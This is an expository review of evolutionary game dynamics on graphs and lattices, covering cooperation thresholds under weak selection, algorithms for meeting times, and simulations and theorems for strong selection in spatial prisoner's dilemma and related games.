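Under birth-death updating, an offspring replaces a neighbour of its parent, so the competing sites are one step apart instead of two. On a regular graph, the same argument gives

$$\rho_C=\frac1N+\frac{w}{2N}\Big[b\,(t_2-t_1)-c\,t_1\Big]=\frac1N-\frac{w}{2N}\Big[b+c\,(N-1)\Big]$$

to first order in *w*. This is below 1/*N* for all positive *b* and *c*, and a larger benefit lowers it slightly further.

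Ohtsuki and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with the pair approximation. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same average benefit, and only the cooperator bears the cost.

### Cooperation on any graph

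Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, proved that for small *w* the threshold under death-birth updating is

$$\left(\frac bc\right)^{*}=\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}$$

on every connected graph, including graphs whose edges have different weights. An individual then interacts with a neighbour, and copies it, in proportion to the weight of the edge between them. If *t*₃ < *t*₁ the ratio is negative and no benefit is large enough, but selection can favour paying a cost to harm others.

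Stars show that a few edges can greatly change the threshold. On a star, a lineage alternates between the hub and an outer site, so the endpoints of one-step and three-step walks have the same distribution and *t*₃ = *t*₁. The table gives the thresholds when each star has many outer sites.

| Graph | Threshold for *b*/*c* |
|---|---|
| One star | infinite |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 5/2 |
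| Two stars joined through an outer site of each | 3 |
| One star with its outer sites linked in pairs | 8 |
| Many stars with all hubs joined to one another | 3/2 |

In the last graph, sites have about two neighbours on average, so the threshold is below the average degree, which is unusual. Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 sites. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit would favour cooperation, and in all of these the threshold exceeded the average degree. Degrees alone do not determine the threshold, since some six-site graphs have the same degrees but different thresholds.

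For many large graphs the threshold is close to 1/*p̄*, where *p̄* is an average of the probability that a neighbour picked by a site would pick that site back. On an unweighted regular graph this probability is 1/*k*. Strong ties between pairs raise it. Suppose 100 individuals all interact with one another, and each is joined to one partner by an edge of weight 100 and to everyone else by edges of weight 1. The exact threshold is 4.13, although everyone has 99 neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) summarises such effects in an "effective degree" for graphs whose sites all have the same total edge weight.

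Allen and colleagues also simulated four uneven networks of 100 sites with a cost of 2.5% of fitness, and the formula accurately predicted where the fixation probability crossed 1/*N*. A graph with a lower threshold is not always better for cooperation, as *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) shows with two uneven populations of 50. The size of the change in fixation probability depends on *b*(*t*₃ − *t*₁) − *ct*₂. A graph can have a low threshold *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁) because the numerator and denominator are both small, and selection then has little effect in either direction.

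### The cost of computing a threshold

On an uneven graph, the meeting times come from a set of linear equations, one for each pair of sites. If *τ*(*i*, *j*) is the expected number of steps until lineages at *i* and *j* meet, then *τ*(*i*, *i*) = 0 and, for *i* ≠ *j*,

$$\tau(i,j)=1+\tfrac12\sum_{k}\Big[p(i,k)\,\tau(k,j)+p(j,k)\,\tau(i,k)\Big].$$

A thousand sites give 499,500 equations. For *N* sites, solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of *N*⁶ operations, and the best general methods for linear equations take about *N*^4.74.

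*Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, April 2026) gives a faster method for computing meeting times. Without the requirement that *τ*(*i*, *i*) = 0, the equations would have a standard form that takes only *N*³ operations to solve. McAvoy handles the requirement by adding one unknown per site. The slowest step is then finding the equations for these *N* unknowns, which takes *N*⁴ operations with ordinary matrix routines and *N*³(ln *N*)² in theory, though McAvoy expects the theoretical version to be slower at practical sizes.

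On a laptop, the *N*⁴ version took 7 seconds for 1,000 sites, 3 minutes for a Facebook network of 2,312 sites and 26 minutes for 4,000 sites. A standard solver for sparse equations took 6 minutes for 150 sites. The slow step depends only on the graph, so it has to be done only once to compare any number of games. A network of 986 email users had a threshold about 5% above those of all 100 rewired networks with the same degrees.

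McAvoy also shows that on the Frucht graph, which has three neighbours per site and no symmetries, the time for two lineages to meet again depends on where they start. Allen and colleagues state that this time is *N* at every site of a regular graph, which is true only on average. Chen's rule is unaffected, because every site has the same return probability 1/*k* and the rule depends only on the average time.

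The restriction to weak selection is essential because, for arbitrary *w*, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine the outcome on every graph unless P = NP. Within weak selection, researchers keep extending the method to new games. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) uses the same expansion and meeting times, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), where the game can change, also needs meeting times for three lineages.

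### Three strengths of selection on a torus

Chen's expansion fixes the graph and lets *w* tend to zero. Cox and Durrett instead let *w* shrink while a torus of *N* sites in *d* ≥ 3 dimensions grows, and they found three outcomes. The outcome depends on how 1/*w*, the time payoffs need to act, compares with two times set by the torus. A lineage spreads over the whole torus in a time of order *N*^(2/*d*), and two lineages meet after a time of order *N*. For a three-dimensional torus of a million sites, these orders are 10,000 and 1,000,000.

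| Selection strength | With *N* = 1,000,000 and *d* = 3 | Density of a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| *w* much larger than *N*^(−2/*d*) | *w* ≫ 0.0001 | follows the reaction-diffusion equation |
| *w* between *N*^(−2/*d*) and 1/*N* | 0.000001 ≪ *w* ≪ 0.0001 | follows *du*/*dt* = *wf*(*u*) |
| *w* much smaller than 1/*N* | *w* ≪ 0.000001 | moves as in the voter model |

Under the strongest selection, different regions of the torus can have different densities, and the boundaries between them move. Under intermediate selection, lineages spread over the whole torus before payoffs act, so only the overall density matters. The equation is mean-field, but *f* still depends on the lattice's lineage probabilities. The population has the same local clustering as the voter equilibrium, and its overall density changes as it would in a well-mixed population playing the modified game.

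The two upper ranges can have different winners. In the stag hunt under death-birth updating, for example, the mixture at 18% stag hunters is repelling. Suppose that stag hunters initially fill a ball of radius 33 sites and hare hunters fill the rest of the torus, so that 15% of the population hunts stag. At *w* = 0.01, where the unit of distance is 10 sites, the reaction-diffusion equation predicts that a ball expands if its radius exceeds about 22 sites, so the stag hunters win. If selection is weak enough for the mean-field equation to apply, the population mixes before selection has much effect. The proportion of stag hunters is then 15% everywhere, which is below 18%, so the hare hunters win.

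A million sites are too few to show the middle range cleanly. At *w* = 0.00001 payoffs need a time of order 100,000, and over that time random copying alone typically moves a density of 1/2 by about 18 percentage points. The mean-field equation then gives only the average tendency. To include the randomness, we can add the drift *wf*(*v*) to the Fisher–Wright diffusion of the density *v*. In the prisoner's dilemma under death-birth updating the factor *A* cancels, as its counterpart did in the pair approximation, and

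$$\rho_C\approx\frac{1-e^{-ws}}{1-e^{-wNs}},\qquad s=\frac bk-c .$$

For very small *w* this reduces to the first-order formula for a large torus. The table gives *ρ*_C as a multiple of 1/*N* for *k* = 6, *c* = 1 and a million sites.

| *w* | *b* = 7 | *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1.0008 | 0.9992 |
| 0.000001 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.00001 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 17 | about 0.000001 |

In the top row, selection favours cooperators with *b* = 7, but their advantage is less than one part in a thousand. The rule *b*/*c* > *k* is consistent with Cox and Durrett's finding that selection has no effect when *w* is much smaller than 1/*N*, because as *w* shrinks the effect keeps the same sign but becomes negligible compared with 1/*N*.

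### How long a coexisting pair lasts

If the payoffs favour whichever strategy is rare, the infinite lattice has an equilibrium where both strategies coexist near some density *ū*. On a finite torus, this coexistence is temporary. Cox and Durrett proved a lower bound on how long it lasts for the strongest of the three ranges. If the torus is divided into *m* blocks, each 1/√*w* sites wide, the density stays close to *ū* until at least time e^(*cm*), where *c* is a positive constant that their proof does not compute. For example, a torus of side 100 at *w* = 0.01 has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 blocks. In the voter model the two types coexist for a time of order *N*, so stabilising payoffs can make coexistence last exponentially longer.

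The true time may be longer still. Cox and Durrett proved that a related process, the contact process with fast voting, dies out by a time of about e^(*CwN* ln *L*), where *L* is the side of the torus and *C* is another constant. Ignoring the logarithm, this exponent is of order *wN*, which is larger than *w*^(3/2)*N*, the number of blocks in three dimensions. They suspect that the larger exponent is right for the lower bound too. Their upper bound does not carry over to games, because the proof relies on infected sites recovering spontaneously, whereas a strategy in a game can only be replaced by a neighbour's.

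The diffusion with drift also gives an exponent of order *wN* for the time until one strategy is lost. In the snowdrift game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 under birth-death updating in three dimensions, where payoffs pull the share of cooperators towards 83%, this time grows roughly as e^(0.01*wN*). With a million sites, the exponent is about 1 at *w* = 0.0001, so payoffs barely prolong coexistence. It is about 10 at *w* = 0.001 and 100 at *w* = 0.01. These figures assume that the density is uniform over the torus, which is doubtful at the two larger values of *w*.

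### Two conditions for being favoured

Mutation prevents fixation and gives "favoured" another meaning. Suppose that each site switches at rate *μ* to a strategy chosen at random from *n*. Selection then favours a strategy if its long-run share is above 1/*n*. Tarnita and coauthors showed that for very weak selection the condition is a weighted sum of three comparisons, which must be positive:

- the strategy's average payoff against all strategies, minus the average of the whole payoff table;
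- its payoff against itself, minus the average payoff of a strategy against itself;
- its average payoff against all strategies, minus the average payoff they earn against it.

The weights depend on the graph and the update rule but not on the game. For birth-death updating on a torus, Cox and Durrett identified them as *S* for the first comparison and *R* for each of the others. In three dimensions, *S* is about 0.32 and *R* is about 0.17.

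Tarnita's formula is linear in the payoffs. For three strategies on the infinite lattice, Durrett had found a condition that is quadratic. Cox and Durrett wrote their paper to understand this discrepancy, and they explained it by the strength of selection. In the middle range, with mutation added, the share *u*ₖ of strategy *k* settles where

$$u_k=\frac1n+\frac{w}{\mu}\,f_k(u),$$

and *f*ₖ is the reaction term for that strategy. If mutation is much stronger than selection, all shares stay close to 1/*n*, and strategy *k* is above 1/*n* exactly when *f*ₖ is positive at the even mixture. Working this out gives Tarnita's formula. Durrett's condition applies without mutation, where selection moves the population to the equilibrium of the modified game, which may be far from even.

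A strategy can be favoured under Tarnita's formula and still be the rarest in the mean-field equation without mutation. In one rock-paper-scissors game, strategy 1 wins 3 from strategy 2, strategy 2 wins 1 from strategy 3, and strategy 3 wins 2 from strategy 1. The loser loses the same amount, and both players receive a bonus of 0.1 whenever different strategies meet. Strategy 1 earns more than the average in an even mixture, so it is favoured under Tarnita's formula. Without mutation, the mean-field equation leads to shares of about 17%, 33% and 50% for strategies 1, 2 and 3.

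For two strategies the conditions agree. Both reduce to *f*(1/2) > 0.

### What a favoured strategy can still lack

On a large torus of three or more dimensions, the reaction term also shows how the 1/*N* test relates to coexistence. The term can be written as *f*(*v*) = *v*(1 − *v*)*g*(*v*), where *g* is linear for any two-strategy game. Over the neutral history of a single mutant, the expected time spent near density *v* is proportional to 1/*v*, so the total drift is proportional to the integral of (1 − *v*)*g*(*v*). Because *g* is linear and the average density under the weight 1 − *v* is 1/3, this integral has the same sign as *g*(1/3), and selection favours the mutant when *g*(1/3) is positive. Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained the same condition from the pair approximation and noted that for large *k* it becomes the "one-third rule" known from well-mixed populations.

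| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Does a single mutant take over with probability above 1/*N*? | *g*(1/3) > 0 |
| Does it take over more often than a single mutant of the other strategy? | *g*(1/2) > 0 |
| Do payoffs hold both strategies in a mixture? | *g*(0) > 0 and *g*(1) < 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma *g* is constant, so the first two conditions agree and the third never holds. In other games the conditions can give different answers. In the snowdrift game under birth-death updating on the three-dimensional torus, for example, the payoffs maintain a mixture of both strategies when *c*/*b* is between 0.40 and 0.86, but a single cooperator and a single defector both have fixation probabilities above 1/*N* only when *c*/*b* is between about 0.59 and 0.74. At *c*/*b* = 0.8 selection opposes a single cooperator, but with stronger selection on a large torus cooperators can persist at a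 frequency of about 17% for an exponentially long time.

Both strategies can also fail the test. In the stag hunt under birth-death updating, *g* is negative below a density of 1/2 and positive above it. A single stag hunter and a single hare hunter each take over with probability below 1/*N*, because each strategy does badly when rare.

The test also applies in the limit of small *w*, where the time to fixation hardly depends on payoffs. Both strategies then persist about as long as the two types do in the voter model, whichever strategy selection favours.

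## Strong selection: where the voter model stops being a guide

Weak-selection formulas average payoffs over the patterns that neutral copying produces. When payoffs are large, they determine most replacements, and the types around a site no longer follow the voter equilibrium. Most simulations of spatial games use payoffs this large, but few theorems cover them.

### From pure copying to copying the better off

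Physicists usually study these games with a noisy imitation rule, which Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, apply to the prisoner's dilemma. A randomly chosen site *x* picks a random neighbour *y*, compares their payoffs and copies *y* with probability

$$W(x\leftarrow y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-(P_y-P_x)/K\big]}.$$

The parameter *K* measures noise. If *y*'s payoff is 1 higher than *x*'s, then *x* copies *y* with probability 99.995% at *K* = 0.1, 73% at *K* = 1 and 50.2% at *K* = 100. As *K* tends to zero, a site copies only neighbours with higher payoffs. As *K* tends to infinity, it copies with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs, which gives the voter model at half speed.

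The formula resembles a standard rule for magnets in which *K* is the temperature. But a magnetic site lowers an energy that it shares with its neighbours, whereas a player raises its own payoff even if this lowers its neighbours' payoffs. Also, a player can adopt only a neighbour's strategy, so a uniform population never changes.

For large *K* the probability is close to

$$\frac12+\frac{P_y-P_x}{4K}.$$

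*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) uses this expansion for a game in which group members contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared out. As in other weak-selection methods, copying is fast and payoffs take effect slowly.

On an edge between a 1 and a 0, the rate at which the 1 replaces the 0 exceeds the reverse rate by (*P*₁ − *P*₀)/(2*K*). Birth-death updating with *w* = 1/*K*, run at half speed, gives the same difference. Noisy imitation with a lot of noise should therefore be as bad for cooperators as birth-death updating.

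Many simulations use a simplified game with a single parameter *b* > 1, the temptation to defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *b* from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. This lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, because a player who faces a defector earns nothing either way. With the lineage probabilities *R* and *S* for birth-death updating in three or more dimensions, the reaction term is

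$$f(u)=-(b-1)\,u(1-u)\,(R+Su),$$

which is negative for every *b* > 1. Near the voter model, then, defectors win this game at any temptation. Simulations far from the voter model give a different answer.

### Nowak and May's game without chance

In 1992 Nowak and May simulated the simplified game on a square grid without noise. Each player meets its eight neighbours and, in one version, itself. All sites then update at once, each taking the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Nowak and Sigmund (1999) report in *Games on Grids* that for *b* between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settles at about 31.8% from many different starting configurations. In a well-mixed population the cooperators would disappear.

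The two limits follow from the payoffs along a border. On a long straight border, a cooperator plays five cooperating neighbours and itself and earns 6, while a defector opposite earns 3*b*. Cooperators therefore advance if *b* < 2. At the corner of a solid block of defectors, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5*b*. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 9, so defectors spread from the corner if *b* > 1.8. When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors spread from corners, and the pattern keeps changing.

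Here the types within two steps of a site determine its next type, so a lineage is not a random walk. Only the starting configuration is random.

Huberman and Glance objected in 1993 that updating every site at the same instant requires a global clock. When they updated one randomly chosen site at a time, defectors took over. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May then varied both the timing and the role of chance. In their version a site becomes a cooperator with probability

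$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{cooperates}} A_i^{\,m}}{\sum_i A_i^{\,m}},$$

where *A*ᵢ is the payoff of neighbour *i*. At *m* = 0 this is neutral copying, at *m* = 1 it is death-birth updating with fitness equal to payoff, and as *m* tends to infinity it becomes the original rule. For very large *m*, cooperators survive high temptations only if all sites update together, which confirms Huberman and Glance's result for that part of the range. At *m* = 1, cooperators survive over a small range of *b*, and that range is wider when sites update one at a time.

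Nowak and Sigmund also describe cases in which cooperators die out even though they earn more on average than defectors. Most defectors are surrounded by other defectors and earn little, but the few next to cooperators earn a lot, and only those few can spread. In weak-selection theory, too, only the payoffs of players who compete for a site matter.

### Extinction thresholds and directed percolation

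Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), added noise and updated one random site at a time. Their players also play against themselves, but have only four neighbours. They simulated grids of 200 to 1,000 sites on a side and measured the density of cooperators once it had settled. At noise level *K* = 0.5, cooperators take over when *b* is below 1.269, both strategies survive between 1.269 and 1.664, and defectors take over above 1.664. At *K* = 0.1, the upper threshold is 1.847.

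Just below the upper threshold, the last cooperators live in small colonies scattered among the defectors. The colonies wander, split, merge and sometimes vanish, but a new one can arise only from an existing one. Just above the lower threshold, the defectors behave similarly. A lone defector earns 4*b* and its cooperating neighbours earn 4, so it soon converts one of them. The two defectors then earn 3*b* each, and if *b* < 4/3 a cooperator soon replaces one of them, leaving a single defector that may have moved one site. These lone defectors can merge when they meet, and noise can cause them to multiply or disappear.

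Many models in which something spreads between neighbours and cannot return once it has died out behave alike near extinction. Physicists call this class *directed percolation*, and it includes the contact process. In two dimensions, the density near the threshold is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to a power of about 0.584, so a tenfold reduction in distance reduces the density to about a quarter. At *K* = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.59 ± 0.03 and 0.62 ± 0.05 at the two thresholds. At *K* = 0.1, the exponent at the upper threshold was 0.56, but they found no clear power law at the lower one. They attribute the lack of a clear power law to the way the wanderers' movement and survival depend on *b* when there is little noise.

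Hauert and Szabó simulated the benefit-and-cost game without self-interaction at *K* = 0.1, on grids of 160,000 to a million sites. They scaled the payoffs so that two cooperators earn 1 each, which leaves the ratio *r* = *c*/(*b* − *c*) as the parameter, where *b* is now the benefit. Cooperators died out above *r* = 0.0211, and the exponent was 0.57. Since *b*/*c* = 1 + 1/*r*, benefits must exceed costs by a factor of about 48 at this threshold, not the factor of 20 given in the paper's summary. The pair approximation puts the threshold at *r* = 0.290, a factor of 4.4. It works well for weak selection, but here it leaves out the loops of the grid and the small clusters in which the last cooperators survive.

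On random graphs with four neighbours per site, cooperators did better than on the grid. Their density fell to zero linearly with distance from the threshold. This exponent of 1 matches directed percolation on trees and in four or more dimensions. *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a 2017 review, reports that directed percolation is the predominant class in models of cooperation. One exception it describes is a game with punishers in which three strategies replace one another in cycles. The cycles grow without limit as a parameter approaches its threshold, and the three-strategy phase ends abruptly while all three are still common on average.

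In Szabó and Tőke's game, every random start leads to the same density of cooperators, so the payoffs sustain the mixture, even on a square grid.

### Evenly matched strategies and the voter model

The voter model becomes a guide again when the remaining strategies have equal payoffs. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012), five cooperative strategies, most of which cooperate only under certain conditions, compete with defectors. Once the defectors have died out, everyone cooperates and earns the same payoff. The five strategies then follow the voter model, and their patches grow logarithmically slowly until one strategy fills the grid.

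*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports the same outcome when cooperators who punish defectors at a loss to themselves compete with cooperators who do not. Once the defectors are gone, there is nobody to punish, so the two types do equally well. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), however, mutation keeps producing a few defectors, who displace the non-punishing cooperators and in turn lose to the punishers. The punishers then take over much faster than they could by drift.

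Ties like these can make a simulation misleading. Under noisy imitation, equally successful neighbours copy each other half the time. If two such strategies start in equal numbers on a 400 by 400 grid, one takes over after about 850,000 updates per site on average. A shorter run that ends with both strategies present is therefore no evidence that payoffs sustain the mixture.

Alliances can also be evenly matched. *Competing associations in six-species predator-prey models* includes a model with eight equivalent alliances, each of three species that prey on one another in a cycle. The borders between alliances seem to disappear roughly as 1/ln *t*, as in the two-dimensional voter model, though the data are noisy at late times. In a version with only two alliances that share no species, patches grow quite differently, so equal strength is not enough to produce voter behaviour. Dornic and colleagues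 expect voter behaviour when two equivalent states compete, no random changes occur inside a patch of either state, and all the randomness is at the borders. Two cyclic alliances do not meet the last two conditions, because their species keep replacing one another everywhere.

In the voter class, the exponent for the final density is 0, so the density jumps from one uniform state to the other at the threshold where the two are evenly matched. *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (2013) measured this exponent in a one-dimensional cooperation model, where clusters were compact and no mixture lasted. In two dimensions, the same model had the exponents of directed percolation, again without a lasting mixture. Exponents near a threshold therefore do not prove that both strategies coexist on one side of it.

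### A prisoner's dilemma under voter rules

In *A voter model of the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Frean and Abraham (2001) kept the payoffs but made each contest as local as possible. At each step, a random site on a two-dimensional grid plays one game with a neighbour, then invades that neighbour with probability proportional to its payoff from that game.

When players always cooperate or always defect, clustering does not help cooperators under this rule. An invasion changes the population only when one player is a cooperator and the other a defector, and in that game the cooperator earns the lowest payoff and the defector the highest. The cooperator's other neighbours do not affect the outcome. In the notation for weak selection, the competitor's partner is always the rival. The model is then a voter model with a constant bias towards defectors at every edge.

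Frean and Abraham used results on voter models to show that, with simple linear strategies, only one strategy survives in the long run. Relatively cooperative strategies can persist indefinitely if three nonlinear strategies beat one another in a cycle. With mutation, the average level of cooperation falls over time. They conclude that spatial structure alone is not enough to maintain cooperation, which is consistent with the weak-selection results for birth-death updating.

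Cycles can also sustain cooperation under noisy imitation. Hauert and Szabó added loners, who decline to play and receive 0.3, as does anyone paired with them. Defectors do better than cooperators, cooperators than loners, and loners than defectors who meet each other. At *r* = 0.4, a cost far above the threshold for two strategies, the square grid settles at 27% cooperators, 23% defectors and 50% loners, while a well-mixed population ends with only loners. On random graphs with four neighbours per site, the three shares are steady for *r* between 0.020 and 0.180 and oscillate between 0.180 and 0.263. Above that, the oscillations grow until one strategy dies out and a second soon follows.

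### Theorems without weak selection

Nicolas Lanchier and co-authors have proved results about lattice games with payoffs of any size. In Lanchier's *Evolutionary games on the lattice: Payoffs affecting birth and death rates* (2013), a player with a positive payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour at a rate equal to that payoff. A player with a negative payoff copies a random neighbour at a rate equal to the payoff's absolute value. Lanchier calls a strategy *selfish* if it earns more against itself than the other strategy earns against it, and *altruistic* if it earns less. Both strategies are selfish in the stag hunt and altruistic in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators are altruistic and defectors are selfish.

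In a well-mixed population, two altruistic strategies coexist, and the starting density decides which of two selfish strategies wins. Lanchier conjectures that on the lattice two altruistic strategies coexist only in a smaller, thorn-shaped region of payoffs, and that they never coexist on a line with nearest-neighbour interactions. When both strategies are selfish, simple arguments about the border between them suggest that the more selfish one wins even if it starts out very rare.

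Foxall and Lanchier (2017), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice: death and birth of the fittest*, study a rule close to Nowak and May's. Each site updates at rate 1 and copies its neighbour with the highest payoff, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Its own payoff does not count. Payoffs are averages over all *N* neighbours within a given range, and each site starts with an independent random type. With the payoffs of the general game, strategy 1 wins from any positive starting density if

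$$(N-1)\,\alpha+\min(\alpha,\beta)>N\max(\gamma,\delta).$$

This condition means that a 1 with at most one neighbour of the other type earns more than any 0 can. It holds for the stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1 on a square grid with eight neighbours, because 7 × 3 + 0 = 21 exceeds 8 × 2 = 16. Stag hunters therefore win even if they start as only 1% of players, whereas in a well-mixed population they need to start as more than half.

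The weaker condition α > max(γ, δ) still guarantees that 1s survive. For example, on a line with nearest neighbours, three 1s in a row never change because the middle one has a higher payoff than any 0.

Foxall and Lanchier studied the prisoner's dilemma on the line with nearest neighbours. In the benefit-and-cost form, their conditions reduce to comparing *b* with 2*c*. Defectors win if *b* < 2*c*, and the system freezes with both strategies present if *b* > 2*c*. In the second case, a defector at the end of a long block copies the cooperator next to it, so long blocks of defectors shrink. When only two defectors remain, each earns *b*/2 from the cooperator on its other side. The bordering cooperators earn only *b*/2 − *c*, so the two defectors keep copying each other. The bordering cooperators also stay as they are, because the cooperators behind them earn *b* − *c*, which is more than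 *b*/2. A pair of defectors between longer blocks of cooperators is therefore permanent.

| Prisoner's dilemma on a line | *b* < 2*c* | *b* > 2*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | Defectors win | Defectors win |
| Noisy imitation, one long border | Defectors advance | Defectors advance |
| Death-birth updating, one long border | Defectors advance | Cooperators advance |
| Copying the best neighbour | Defectors win | Frozen mixture |

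Foxall and Lanchier also identify payoffs for which a block of at least three 1s has a chance of at least (7 − 3√5)/2, or about 15%, of never losing a site, whatever surrounds it. A random start contains infinitely many such blocks, so some of them last forever and spread, and strategy 1 wins. For payoffs that reward being different, with α = δ < β = γ, they prove coexistence on the line when the range is large. If one type is missing from a stretch of the line, players of that type at the edge of the stretch earn especially high payoffs, so the type soon moves back in.

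Köppl and colleagues allow vacant sites. Players die at rate 1 and send offspring to neighbouring sites at a rate of λ times the exponential of their payoff, and the offspring survive only on vacant sites. If λ is high enough for a population with zero payoffs to survive, and α > 0, β ≥ 0, γ ≤ 0 and δ ≤ 0, then the 1s win, however small α is. The two types are equivalent when all four payoffs are zero, so even a very small reward to the 1s for being near each other is enough to favour them.

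Köppl and colleagues also prove that with the other three payoffs fixed, strategy 1 wins once α is large enough. When α is large, a small block of 1s replaces its losses so quickly that it outlives the surrounding 0s and spreads into the sites they leave. The theorem does not give a threshold for α, so it does not settle the prisoner's dilemma, where α must stay below γ. The theorems for positive payoffs also do not cover most games in which both strategies might coexist, because the process for those games is not attractive and the usual comparisons fail.

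### Extrapolating from weak selection

Some weak-selection results carry over to larger payoffs. In the game of producers and cheaters, predictions for vanishing *w* were still reasonable at *w* = 1/2. On the line, the outcome changes at *b*/*c* = 2 both for death-birth updating, at any selection strength that keeps fitness positive, and for copying the best neighbour, although the two rules give different outcomes above that ratio. The weak-selection limit is also correct for noisy imitation on the square grid. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), simulated the simplified game without self-interaction on grids of up to 2,000 by 2,000 sites. As the noise *K* grows, the highest *b* at which cooperators survive falls to 1, the value the reaction term gives for three or more dimensions.

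But their results for smaller *K* could not have been predicted from that limit. On the square grid the threshold rises as noise decreases, reaches a maximum near *K* = 0.32 and then falls back to 1 as *K* tends to zero. At a fixed *b* just above 1, cooperators therefore survive only with moderate noise, and defectors win when noise is very low or high.

The threshold also differs between lattices with the same number of neighbours. The kagome lattice is made of triangles that meet at their corners, and each site has four neighbours, as on the square grid. Its threshold is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily as noise increases. Chen's rule for death-birth updating, by contrast, gives the same weak-selection threshold on every regular graph with the same *k* and *N*.

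A small colony shows why triangles matter when there is no noise. Suppose cooperators on the square grid hold a block of four sites and have just gained a fifth site next to it. One defector now touches both the new site and the block, and earns 2*b*. The cooperators it touches earn 2 and 1, so it displaces them for any *b* > 1. On the kagome lattice, suppose a triangle of cooperators has gained one site in an adjoining triangle. The defector on the adjoining triangle's third site also earns 2*b*, but it touches the cooperator shared by both triangles, who earns 3. The cooperators therefore keep spreading if *b* < 3/2. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives at zero noise when overlapping triangles connect the whole lattice, except in one dimension.

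Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, note that spatial games are known to be more sensitive to local symmetries than physicists' models of magnets. They compare noisy versions of two rules, one in which a player adopts a neighbour's strategy and one in which a player imposes its own strategy on a neighbour. On a regular lattice, the two rules differ only when payoffs affect strategy changes.

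Wang and colleagues simulate death-birth updating at two selection strengths on a 100 by 100 torus, with *b* = 1.7 in the simplified game and a random initial mixture. At a selection strength of 0.01, the density of cooperators drifts much as in the voter model until one strategy takes over. At 0.1, both strategies persist in a fluctuating mixture. Wang and colleagues present one typical pattern for each strength, so the comparison does not show where between 0.01 and 0.1 the change occurs.

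Weak payoffs can sustain a mixture of strategies. With the same payoffs on an infinite three-dimensional lattice, the reaction term for death-birth updating has an attracting density at about 16% cooperators, so both strategies coexist for every sufficiently small *w*. Wang and colleagues used a two-dimensional grid of only 10,000 sites. Neutral copying alone would bring it to fixation in about 20,000 units of time on average, and payoffs at a strength of 0.01 may be too weak to prevent that. If so, a larger grid at the same strength would keep both strategies for much longer.
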